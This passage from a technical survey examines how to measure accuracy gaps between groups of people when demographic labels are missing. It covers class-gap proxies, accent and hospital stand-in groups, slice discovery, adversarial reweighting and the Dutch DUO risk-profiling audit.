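The simplest remedy is to make mistakes on hard classes count for more during training. Benz and colleagues gave each class a weight of 1, then after every pass through the data added 0.05 if the class's accuracy was below overall accuracy and subtracted 0.05 if it was above. On CIFAR-10, the worst shortfall shrank from about 9 points to less than 3, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.1%. With adversarial training, the shortfall on ordinary images shrank from about 30 points to 10, while overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

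Heavier weighting shows a weakness of class accuracy. Class accuracy, which many papers call recall, counts only cases that truly belong to the class, so a model can raise it by overusing that label. When Benz and colleagues set the weight for cats to 100 and left the others at 1, accuracy for cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 60.9%. The other nine classes must have averaged about 57%.

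Zhu and colleagues narrowed the gap without this trade-off. An image classifier first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and then calculates a score for each class. In hard classes, the features vary more from one image to the next. The method therefore requires the correct class to win by a larger margin when that class is hard. During training, it divides the scores by a number that depends on the true class y:

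$$\gamma_y \propto \left(\lVert\hat{\mu}_y\rVert^2+\lVert\hat{s}_y\rVert^2\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_y$ is the average of the features in the class, and $\lVert\hat{s}_y\rVert^2$ is their average squared distance from it. A larger γ shrinks the differences between scores, so the network must give the correct class a bigger lead to reach the same training loss. The cube root comes from an upper limit that Zhu and colleagues prove on the error rate for new images. For a fixed average margin, this choice of γ minimises the part of the limit that depends on the features. The method also penalises images of the same class whose features are far apart.

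On CIFAR-10, the method produced these accuracies:

| Class | Standard training | With margin regularization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile (best) | 91.4% | 92.1% | +0.7 |
| Ship | 85.5% | 87.4% | +1.9 |
| Dog | 70.5% | 77.3% | +6.8 |
| Bird | 70.1% | 78.3% | +8.2 |
| Cat (worst) | 62.5% | 71.6% | +9.1 |
| **Class gap** | **28.9 points** | **20.5 points** | **−8.4** |

The five classes left out of the table also improved, by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The gap before treatment is much larger than the 10.8 points in Tian and colleagues' results, mainly because Zhu and colleagues used only a tenth of the training images. They explain that accuracy with the full set is so high that the classes hardly differ. The treatment also helped on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, where average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.9% in the hardest third of classes and from 84.5% to 85.9% in the easiest third.

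Two of the rival methods in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, DRO and FairDRO, aim to improve results for the worst-served group and need group labels. Zhu and colleagues had none, so they treated each class as a group and supplied class labels instead. On CIFAR-100, DRO raised accuracy in the hardest third by only 0.5 points and FairDRO by only 1.0, compared with 5.2 for the new method.

### Ballot's case for the class gap

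In 2024, Gao and colleagues brought the class gap and class-wise variance to software engineering with a pruning method called Ballot. They compared classes because image and language tasks usually lack the sensitive attribute and the favourable outcome that parity metrics need. In their face-recognition example, they treat a class gap as unequal service between users.

They judge pruning by how much it *increases* the gap. If d is the class gap or the class-wise variance, pruning counts as fair when

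$$d(\text{pruned model}) - d(\text{original model}) \le \delta,$$

where δ is a tolerance chosen by the user. This avoids part of the problem with hard classes, because both models face the same ones.

Ballot builds on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small part that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. The standard way to find this part is to train the full network, remove the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining connections to their starting values and train again. In the removal step, Ballot instead removes the neurons it most often flags as a source of conflict between two training losses, the usual one and one that gives more weight to classes with low accuracy. If the retrained network is less fair than the original, Ballot returns to weights from an early stage of training and tries again.

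The table shows results for ResNet-50, a common image network, after each method removed 95% of its parameters.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 class gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA class gap | LFW accuracy | LFW class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 61.3 points | 97.1% | 1.1 points | 98.7% | 1.2 points |
| Magnitude pruning | 58.9% | 74.9 | 95.3% | 4.0 | 96.4% | 3.4 |
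| Standard lottery ticket | 61.5% | 70.6 | 96.9% | 3.8 | 97.0% | 3.2 |
| Ballot | 64.5% | 62.4 | 97.0% | 1.4 | 98.5% | 1.2 |

Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and then fine-tunes the network, widened the gap on CIFAR-100 by 13.6 points and lowered overall accuracy by 5 points. Ballot kept both the gap and overall accuracy close to those of the original network. On CelebA and LFW, two collections of face photographs, the task was to classify gender, so the gap between classes was also the gap between sensitive groups.

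Ballot's evaluation also covered TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and Moji, a set of tweets, but some of the published figures for both datasets can't be right. On Moji, the class-wise variance reaches 0.4469, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. On TinyImageNet, every variance exceeds its maximum possible value, a quarter of the squared gap. For each dataset, the variance, the gap or both must be wrong, so neither dataset adds reliable evidence.

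Moji has sensitive-attribute labels, contrary to the premise of the argument. The dataset records whether each tweet is in "Standard American English" or "African American English", and the model predicts whether the tweet is positive or negative. Gao and colleagues report the accuracy gap between positive and negative tweets, which would be zero for a model that was equally accurate on both, even if it did much worse on African American English. With the dialect labels, they could have compared accuracy on the two dialects directly. Before falling back on classes, an evaluator should check whether the dataset lacks a sensitive attribute.

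### Whether classes can stand for people

A natural objection is that fairness is owed to people, so the groups in a fairness measure must be socially meaningful. Trucks, for example, are not owed the same recognition accuracy as cars. On this view, most of the results above describe uneven accuracy, which is worth knowing about but is not unfairness in the usual sense.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. It fails in face recognition with one class per user, because the class gap there compares how well the system serves two actual people. Even then, the gap alone can't show whether the badly served users have anything in common, such as darker skin, so someone would have to look at who they are.

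It has more force when the classes are conditions that people can have. If a model predicts whether patients have a disease, the class gap is the difference between the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, so it compares missed cases with false alarms. It isn't obvious that these rates should be equal. Doctors who screen for a deadly but treatable disease may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case, and the resulting class gap wouldn't mean that the model treats any group of patients unfairly.

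On object datasets such as CIFAR-10, the objection holds for the classes themselves, but a class gap can still harm people. In Benz and colleagues' driving example, low accuracy for the class "human" endangers every pedestrian. However, the harm comes from the low accuracy on that one important class, so narrowing the gap by making the car worse at recognising trucks would help nobody.

Defenders of the class gap also reply that a training method that neglects hard classes may neglect badly served groups of people as well. If so, a large class gap could be a warning sign even where the classes have no social meaning. This claim needs empirical evidence, because nothing in the mathematics requires the class gap and the gap between groups of people to rise and fall together.

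### A class gap of zero with a hidden gap of 50 points

Suppose a model predicts one of two classes. In each class, 90% of the cases come from group M and 10% from group F, but the dataset doesn't record the groups.

| | Share of each class | Accuracy in class 1 | Accuracy in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Group F | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Whole class | 100% | 80% | 80% |

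Accuracy in each class is (0.9 × 85%) + (0.1 × 35%) = 80%, so the gap between the classes is zero. The gap between groups M and F is 50 points. The model's 35% accuracy for group F is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

The general formula makes the reason clear. The accuracy of a class is an average over the groups in it:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(c) = \sum_g P(G=g \mid Y=c)\,\mathrm{Acc}(c,g),$$

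where Acc(c, g) is the accuracy for members of group g in class c. A small group has little weight in the average, and if it loses the same amount of accuracy in every class, its losses cancel when someone subtracts one class from another.

The class gap can also overstate the gap between groups. Suppose groups M and F both have 95% accuracy in class 1 and 65% in class 2, a class gap of 30 points. If both groups have the same mix of classes, there is no gap between them. If 80% of M and 20% of F belong to class 1, accuracy is 89% for M and 71% for F. This 18-point gap is the class gap multiplied by the difference in the groups' class 1 shares, 30 × (0.8 − 0.2). The class gap can therefore provide some information about the group gap when the groups have different base rates.

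Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, define a group as a combination of a class and an attribute, such as blond men. They prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, their measure of class difference can't exceed ε either. This is because the accuracy of each class is an average of the accuracies of its groups, so it can't lie outside their range. A large class difference therefore proves that some groups differ, although they may differ only because one class is harder. Groups can still differ widely when the class difference is small, as the 50-point example shows.

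### Experiments that hid the group labels

Li and colleagues nevertheless found that class differences can be useful in practice. They studied datasets with a *spurious cue*, a feature that usually appears with a class but doesn't define it. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, consists of birds pasted onto landscape photographs. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by using the background but fail on waterbirds over land.

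Their method, BAM, trains in two stages. In the first, each training image gets an extra adjustable term that can supply its correct answer, which leaves the network free to learn only the easy images and so to rely even more on the cue. In the second, the same network continues training with extra weight on the images it got wrong, which tend to be those where the cue misleads. Someone then has to decide when to stop and which settings to use. With group labels for a validation set, the obvious choice is the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Without them, Li and colleagues chose the version with the smallest *ClassDiff*, the average difference in accuracy between pairs of classes:

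$$\mathrm{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mathrm{Acc}(i)-\mathrm{Acc}(j)\right|.$$

With two classes, ClassDiff equals the class gap. With three, it is two thirds of the class gap, because the accuracy differences between the best and middle classes and between the middle and worst classes add up to the difference between the best and worst. The paper's four main datasets each have two or three classes, so choosing by ClassDiff gave the same result as choosing by the class gap would have.

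After choosing a version, they used the group labels of the test set to measure worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Hidden attribute | Standard training | BAM, chosen with group labels | BAM, chosen by ClassDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 72.6% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 47.2% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 67.9% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
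| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 57.4% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Hiding the labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on CelebA and barely lowered it on three other datasets. By comparison, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing the version with the best *average* accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 25 points. ClassDiff did about as well with JTT, an older two-stage method, whose worst-group accuracy fell by 3.3 points on CelebA and 1.6 on MultiNLI and rose slightly on Waterbirds.

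These are good results, but CelebA is the only one of the four datasets whose hidden groups are groups of people. The groups in CivilComments depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female", not on who wrote it. The drop was largest on CelebA, the case closest to a demographic audit, but it comes from only three training runs, whose results varied by about as much as the drop.

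Choosing a version is also easier than measuring the hidden gap. A rule succeeds if ClassDiff is smallest at about the time worst-group accuracy is highest, whatever their values. On CelebA, the chosen model had 88.4% average accuracy and 80.1% in the worst group. The best group can't be below the average, so a gap of at least 8.3 points remained. The same calculation gives at least 9.5 points on MultiNLI, and neither figure could have been calculated from the class accuracies.

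ClassDiff also had to be checked for instability. On Waterbirds, it fluctuated sharply after the first 30 passes through the data, when the network was no longer learning anything useful, so Li and colleagues ignored any result where it had changed by more than 10 points from one pass to the next. A small difference can come from a model that performs poorly on every class, as with the coin flip in gender classification.

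A small number of group labels could replace ClassDiff. Using group labels for only 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about 60 images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2%. This rose to 88.4% with 10% of the set labeled and 89.1% with 20%, about 240 images, which ClassDiff matched without any group labels. So for choosing among versions of this model, the class labels worked about as well as 240 group labels, though the group labels would also have allowed a rough estimate of the gap itself.

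Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested a related rule on a larger scale. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and hospital notes. They report that choosing the model with the highest *worst-class accuracy* was "surprisingly effective" even without group labels. Unlike ClassDiff, this rule doesn't favor a model just because its accuracy is equally low in every class. Given one model with class accuracies of 60% and 60% and another with 90% and 80%, ClassDiff selects the first and worst-class accuracy selects the second. However, two of the 12 datasets have no attribute labels, so results on those two can't show whether the rule finds models that serve hidden groups well.

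### When the class gap follows hidden groups

A simple model explains why these rules can work. Call a case an exception if the spurious cue points to the wrong class, like a waterbird over land. Let $q_c$ be the share of exceptions in class c, and let $d_c$ be the number of points by which accuracy is lower for them than for other cases in the class. If the two classes are otherwise equally easy,

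$$\mathrm{Class\ gap} = |q_1 d_1 - q_2 d_2|.$$

Suppose half of class 1 and a tenth of class 2 are exceptions, and accuracy in both classes is 50 points lower for exceptions than for other examples. The class gap is 25 − 5 = 20 points. If better training reduces the loss for exceptions to 10 points, the class gap falls to 4. In this example, someone who tracks only the class gap can tell that the true gap is shrinking, although the class gap is well below it.

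If a tenth of *each* class are exceptions, the class gap is zero before and after. The 50-point example has this structure, with group F as the exceptions. The class gap responds to a hidden group only if the group's losses are larger in one class than the other, either because its members are more common in that class or because the model makes more mistakes about them there.

A spurious cue often produces such an imbalance. Yang and colleagues describe the effect by writing the probability of a class as a product of three terms:

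$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\mathrm{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{core}}$ stands for the features that define the class, such as the shape of a bird, and $a$ for other attributes, such as the background or a person's gender. The middle term equals 1 if the attribute carries no information about the class. If blond hair is much more common among the women in the training data than among the men, the term raises the probability of "blond" for women and lowers it for men. A network that learns this pattern makes extra mistakes on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA. Those mistakes lower the accuracy of the class "blond", so they can show up in the class gap.

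This explanation is incomplete. Li and colleagues also built versions of Waterbirds in which both classes had the same size and the same share of exceptions, such as 1,800 typical birds and 200 exceptions per class. In these and all their other artificial settings, smaller accuracy differences between classes still went with higher worst-group accuracy. Either the background misled the network more about one kind of bird than the other, or both measures changed during training for some other reason.

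Models perform poorly on many groups even without such a cue. A group may be rare in the training data, or have poorer photographs, in every class. *Change is Hard* classifies only four of its 12 datasets as having a spurious correlation, so even benchmarks chosen to study subgroups often lack one.

The Gender Shades audit provides a real example, because readers can use its published error rates to compute the accuracy gap first without the skin-type labels and then with them. For a gender classifier, the class gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women.

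| System | Class gap (men and women) | Hidden gap (lighter and darker skin) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8.1 points | 12.2 points |
| IBM | 14.7 points | 19.2 points |
| Face++ | 20.6 points | 11.8 points |

An auditor without skin-type labels would have ranked Face++ as the least even of the three systems, but by skin type it was the most even, narrowly ahead of Microsoft. The class gap correctly measured the accuracy difference between men and women for all three systems, but it was a poor guide to the difference between people with lighter and darker skin.

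## When the groups come from other records or from a search for errors

A dataset without demographic labels usually records something besides the correct answers, such as the hospital that took each X-ray, the device that captured a voice or the language of a question. An evaluator can group the data by these records. If no record looks useful, an algorithm can search the model's mistakes for cases that have something in common. Either way, the evaluator measures the accuracy gap between stand-in groups, and this gap can be much smaller or larger than the gap between demographic groups.

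### Groups from existing records

The evaluator picks a recorded field and calculates the accuracy gap across its values. It's best to pick the field before seeing results, because with enough fields, one will show a large gap by chance.

In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speech-recognition systems on role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. The 156 speakers described their own accents, and reviewers checked the descriptions against sample recordings. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The table shows five of the systems.

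| System | Average error | Best accent | Worst accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | Australian, 4.7% | Scottish, 11.1% | 6.4 points |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | Australian, 5.2% | Chinese, 12.9% | 7.7 |
| Canary-1B v2 | 11.2% | Australian, 6.6% | Singaporean, 14.9% | 8.3 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 15.0% | Australian, 8.1% | Chinese, 20.1% | 12.0 |
| Whisper Large v2 | 16.0% | Australian, 9.3% | Indian, 33.0% | 23.7 |

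A single accent can determine the size of the gap. Without the Indian speakers, Whisper v2's gap would be 8.9 points, smaller than its successor's. Models can also rank differently when the gap is measured as a ratio instead of a difference. Parakeet has a smaller gap than Canary in points, but its worst error rate is 2.5 times its best, compared with 2.3 times for Canary.

This gap directly measures the harm to a caller whom the system misunderstands because of an accent. Using it as evidence about race, age or sex is riskier, because the accent groups differ in other ways. All 11 speakers with Chinese accents were 30 or younger, while none of the speakers from the southern United States were. Nine of the ten British speakers were women. Datasets also differ in their microphones and topics. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which tracks speech recognition of minority accents across successive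 models, deals with this by using mainstream US English as a control accent in every dataset.

Gaps can be much larger in other language tasks. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper detected the language being spoken with 100% accuracy for Midwestern English and 61.4% for Malaysian-accented English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) groups languages by the amount of resources available for training models on them. On a test where guessing gives 50%, the language model Gemma 4 averaged 98.9% in the best-resourced languages, while all six model families scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced ones.

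The size of a language gap also depends on the test. *XLGoBench* (2026) sets the same algorithmic tasks in several languages. Models scored nearly 100% in every language on simple versions, and gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), Kim, Uhlig and colleagues instead had native-speaking programmers write 30 coding tasks for each of ten languages, based on local problems such as Czech typesetting rules. These tasks are realistic, but they differ between languages. Twenty of the 30 Korean tasks are in the category "Cultural & Other", compared with five of the Serbian ones, so a gap between Korean and Serbian could come from the tasks instead of the language. With only 30 tasks per language, a single task also changes a language's score by 3.3 points.

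Some records describe questions rather than people. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that frontier models were 14.5 points less accurate on regional questions whose answers appear mainly in local sources than on questions about widely documented regional facts. People who depend on local knowledge may well get worse answers as a result, but measuring that would require knowing who asks which questions.

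### How mixed groups shrink a gap

A stand-in group usually contains people from several demographic groups, which makes any accuracy gap between those demographic groups look smaller. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for group M and 70% accurate for group F, and nothing else affects its accuracy. Hospital 1's patients are 70% M and hospital 2's are 30% M. Accuracy is then (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 70%) = 84% at hospital 1 and 76% at hospital 2. The gap between the hospitals is 8 points, although the gap between M and F is 20.

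In general, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of group M in the two stand-in groups,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{stand-in}} = |p_1-p_2| \times \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{true}}.$$

The full gap appears only if each stand-in group consists entirely of one demographic group. It disappears if both hospitals have the same mix of patients, as it did between the two classes in the earlier 50-point example.

An evaluator who knows the shares can reverse the calculation and get 8 / 0.4 = 20 points. But this works only if accuracy depends on nothing except demographic group. Suppose one hospital has an old scanner that lowers accuracy by 5 points for all its patients. The gap between hospitals becomes 3 or 13 points, depending on which hospital has the scanner, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of 7.5 or 32.5 points instead of 20.

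### What an unrestricted search finds

An obvious alternative is to search every possible group for the one with the lowest accuracy. But if the search can put any cases together, it will simply collect the mistakes. Let e be the overall error rate and s the share of the data in the group. The worst possible group of that size has an error rate of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{e}{s}\right).$$

If the group is no larger than the set of mistakes, the search can fill it with mistakes and reach 100% error. If the group is larger, the search can include every mistake and fill the rest with correct cases. For a model with 5% error, it can therefore always find a tenth of the cases with 50% error, leaving no errors in the other nine tenths. If the search picks exactly the mistakes, the gap between them and the remaining cases is 100 points for any model that gets at least one case right and one wrong, so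 the search adds no information beyond the overall error rate.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, raise a similar concern about methods that identify the "least advantaged group" from a model's results. Such a group may consist mainly of misclassified cases, and improving accuracy on those cases may not help a community that is actually disadvantaged.

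If the overall error rate is e, a group that makes up a share s of the population can have an error rate of at most e/s, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. For example, if the overall error rate is 5%, a group that makes up a fifth of the population has an error rate of at most 25%. For a group that makes up 5% of the population or less, e/s is 100% or more, so it doesn't limit the group's error rate.

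### Weighting or restricting the groups

Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, give small groups less weight. A loss is a penalty for a prediction, and if the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a group's average loss is its error rate. Their measure compares each group g with the whole population and multiplies the difference by a weight w(g):

$$\mathrm{MWLD}(w) = \max_g\, w(g)\,\bigl|\mathrm{E}[\ell \mid g]-\mathrm{E}[\ell]\bigr|.$$

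If every group has equal weight, the search is again unrestricted, and they prove that no method can estimate its result reliably from a limited sample. They therefore weight each group by $s^k$, where s is the group's share of the population and k is between 0 and 1. This makes the measure easy to calculate, because the group with the largest weighted difference always consists of the cases with the highest losses or those with the lowest. The program only has to sort the cases by loss and find the cutoff.

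No group g can differ from the average by more than MWLD(w)/w(g). A smaller k gives small groups more protection but requires more data. In the published guarantee, halving the margin of error takes 16 times as many cases when k = 1 and 64 times as many when k = 1/2.

Weighting alone doesn't make the search informative about accuracy, though. If a loss is either 0 or 1, any group is allowed and e is below one half, the measure equals $e^k(1-e)$, which depends only on the overall error rate. For e = 5% and k = 1/2, it is 0.212. A tenth of the population could then differ from the average by up to 0.212/√0.1, or 67 points, giving an error rate of up to 72%. The simple e/s ceiling is lower, at 50%. A graded loss, which is larger when the model is confidently wrong, adds information, but the worst group still consists of the cases with the largest losses.

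Restricting the groups is more useful. Khani and colleagues also define a version that gives zero weight to every group except those formed from chosen attributes, such as race and age. Write A for the chosen attributes and $\sigma_A$ for the standard deviation of average loss across their values, counting each value by its share of the population. Then for any group made up of those values,

$$\bigl|\mathrm{E}[\ell \mid g]-\mathrm{E}[\ell]\bigr| \le \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

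The same calculation, though intended for sensitive attributes, also works for hospitals. Suppose ten hospitals each treat a tenth of the patients, and the error rate is 4% at five of them and 6% at the others. The standard deviation is 1 point, so no hospital can be more than 1/√0.1 = 3.2 points from the average of 5%. This limits its error rate to 8.2%, far below the 50% that would be possible if we knew only the overall error rate. The formula also covers every combination of hospitals, but it doesn't limit the error rates of women and men within a hospital, because no combination of hospitals separates them.

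### Searching for mistakes that have something in common

*Slice discovery* restricts the search differently. A slice is a set of cases that share a characteristic, such as photographs taken at night, and the algorithm looks for slices where the model does badly. Most methods start from an *embedding*, which represents each case as a list of numbers so that similar cases have similar lists. They often take the embedding from one of the last layers of the model under test, then group similar cases with a clustering algorithm.

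*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the model's mistakes to the clustering. The method needs the model's predictions and a set of cases whose correct answers are known.

1. **Embed the cases.** For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP gives images and text comparable lists of numbers, which makes the last step possible.
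2. **Fit the slices.** Domino assumes that there are 25 slices, each with its own typical embedding, mix of true classes and mix of predictions. At the start, it assigns each slice to one cell of the confusion matrix, such as false positives. It then calculates how likely each case is to belong to each slice, uses those probabilities to update the slices, and repeats both calculations. The aim is to maximise
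$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$
where $z_i$ is the embedding of case i, $y_i$ its true class, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $S_j$ slice j. A larger γ puts more emphasis on errors and less on similarity. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10.
3. **Keep the worst slices.** Domino ranks slices by how much the mix of predictions differs from the mix of true classes. Suppose a slice consists mostly of empty skies, where 5% of the images contain a bird but the model reports one in 65%. The score is |0.65 − 0.05| + |0.35 − 0.95| = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.
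4. **Describe them.** Domino averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for its most common class and returns the phrase whose embedding fits the remainder best.

The ranking in step 3 can miss slices with many errors. If half of a slice is positive and the model gets every case wrong, half of the predictions are also positive, so the score is zero. Starting from the cells of the confusion matrix makes such slices less likely because it tends to separate false positives from false negatives.

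Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known slice on which the model did badly. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the combinations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs where the model relied on a spurious cue, dividing the cases by confusion-matrix cell worked better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give "a false sense of security" and recommend also running standard tests on accurately labeled, representative data.

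The accuracy of a slice isn't comparable with that of a demographic group. Domino uses the true classes and the predictions to form its slices, so some of a slice's low accuracy results from how it was selected. It is fairer to turn the slice's description into a rule that doesn't depend on the model's mistakes, such as "photographs of empty skies", and measure accuracy on new cases that fit the rule.

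A search is also limited to errors that occur in the test data. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups cases by which training examples influenced the predictions, so that the mistakes in a slice have the same cause. It notes that the validation set must include the kind of error the user wants to detect. For example, searching a test set that has no recordings of older speakers won't reveal that a model gets their speech wrong.

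### Adversaries that look for weak spots

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, search for groups during training. Their method, ARL, trains two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary sees each person's recorded features x and correct answer y, but not race or sex, and produces a score f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The score determines how much a mistake on that person counts:

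$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)},$$

where n is the number of people. The adversary adjusts its scores to make the learner's weighted loss as large as possible, and the learner then adjusts its predictions to make it smaller. The people with high weights are the discovered group.

A simple adversary restricts the search. Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, which bases its score on a weighted sum of the features and the correct answer. It can pick out a region where mistakes are common, such as young people with a positive outcome, but not mistakes scattered at random. They compared this with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which concentrates on the worst set of cases above a chosen size, whether or not those cases share any features. When they set that size to 20% and deliberately corrupted some labels, the two methods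 performed almost equally until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO's performance dropped substantially.

Even a restricted adversary can pick out something other than a demographic group. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, ARL's weights formed two clusters, near 1 and near 4. The high weights went to the people it misclassified and to all the high earners it classified correctly. The high-weight group therefore largely matched the high-earner class, which makes up only 23% of the dataset, and comparing accuracy between high and low weights would come close to measuring the accuracy gap between high and low earners.

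Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other data, to check whether demographic groups could be identified from it. The model predicted race correctly 90% of the time on Adult, 94% on a law-school dataset and 61% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They suggest this helps explain why ARL improved results for the worst-served group on the first two datasets but not on COMPAS. The evidence is weak because they don't compare these figures with the accuracy of always guessing the most common race. In a dataset where 90% of people are white, that guess would be right 90% of the time.

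### Whether discovered groups match demographic groups

The most informative check comes from the Netherlands, where DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm between 2012 and 2023 to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The algorithm calculated a risk score from type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. In 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background.

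In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether clustering could have revealed this without data on migration background. Their program started with 214,599 students from 2014 in a single cluster. It repeatedly split the cluster in which "high risk" labels varied most into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance, until further splits would have made the clusters too small. They built the clusters from 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%, so that chance patterns found during clustering wouldn't be mistaken for real differences. Afterwards, they used national statistics to estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster.

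| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Labeled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The two percentages rise together, so the clustering was useful to auditors as a lead. But the top cluster is a poor substitute for the demographic group. Most of its members didn't have a non-European background. By these estimates, it contained only about 35% of the students who did, and the middle cluster contained about half.

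An auditor who reported the gap between clusters as the gap between demographic groups could also have been far off. The algorithm labeled students high risk at rates that differed by 47 points between the top and bottom clusters. The clusters' shares of students with a non-European background differ by 31 points, so even if the algorithm had labeled every such student high risk and nobody else, the gap between clusters would have been only 31 points. The remaining difference must come from other characteristics. If background instead made no difference within a cluster, the table would imply that the algorithm labeled about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk and 18% of the others, a gap of 10 points.

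This audit compared how often students received a label, not how often the label was correct. Holstege and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy for the full population because DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the students. The task was easier than most because the program clustered students by the three characteristics the algorithm used, which were closely related to migration background.

Demographic groups are harder to find in images. A model's embeddings often contain demographic information even if nobody trained the model to record it. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) predicted patients' sex, age and race from the embeddings of a chest X-ray model, with AUCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. But a predictor like this is trained with demographic labels, and a clustering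 algorithm, which uses none, may group the images by something else.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why models that detect a collapsed lung perform differently for men and women. They clustered X-rays by the model's embeddings and compared the best and worst clusters. The clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model consistently gave a higher probability of a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the lung was collapsed. In one dataset, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women without a collapsed lung had drains.

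When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. The search had found a likely cause of the gap between the sexes, which is arguably more useful than finding the sexes, since engineers can try to stop a model from relying on drains. But the gap between clusters would have been a poor estimate of the gap between men and women. If drains changed the error rate by 50 points and nothing else mattered, the dilution formula gives a difference of only 0.083 × 50, or about 4 points, between the error rates of men and women without a collapsed lung.

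Searching for errors only among uncertain predictions can also miss most of the disparity between groups. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on COMPAS without race, then compared its error rates for two racial groups at different levels of confidence. The rates differed by at most 13 percentage points where confidence was below 60%, but by 35 to 37 points where it was above 80%. In those confident predictions, the classifier missed 39% of the reoffenders in one group and 2% in the other.

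Clusters can be useful even when they aren't a good measure, but Lin and colleagues needed the real race labels to discover this in their pruning experiment with clusters of similar faces.

### Methods that train without labels but need them for testing

Research on "fairness without demographics" depends on demographic labels in the same way. Most of these methods don't need the labels for training, but their inventors use them to show that the methods work. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from their training, validation and test data and used them only to calculate results for each group. Ni and colleagues trained their method without race, then used race to measure demographic parity and equalized odds. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists many more methods designed for data with no demographic labels, and most evaluations of those methods use metrics that require group labels.

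Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, use the labels more indirectly. Their method, DAFH, learns to sort people into groups and trains a separate classifier for each group. Each classifier is meant to be at least as accurate for its group's members as a single classifier for everyone or any other group's classifier. Cai and colleagues removed the sensitive attributes from the training data, then used them to build rival methods and to see who was in the learned groups.

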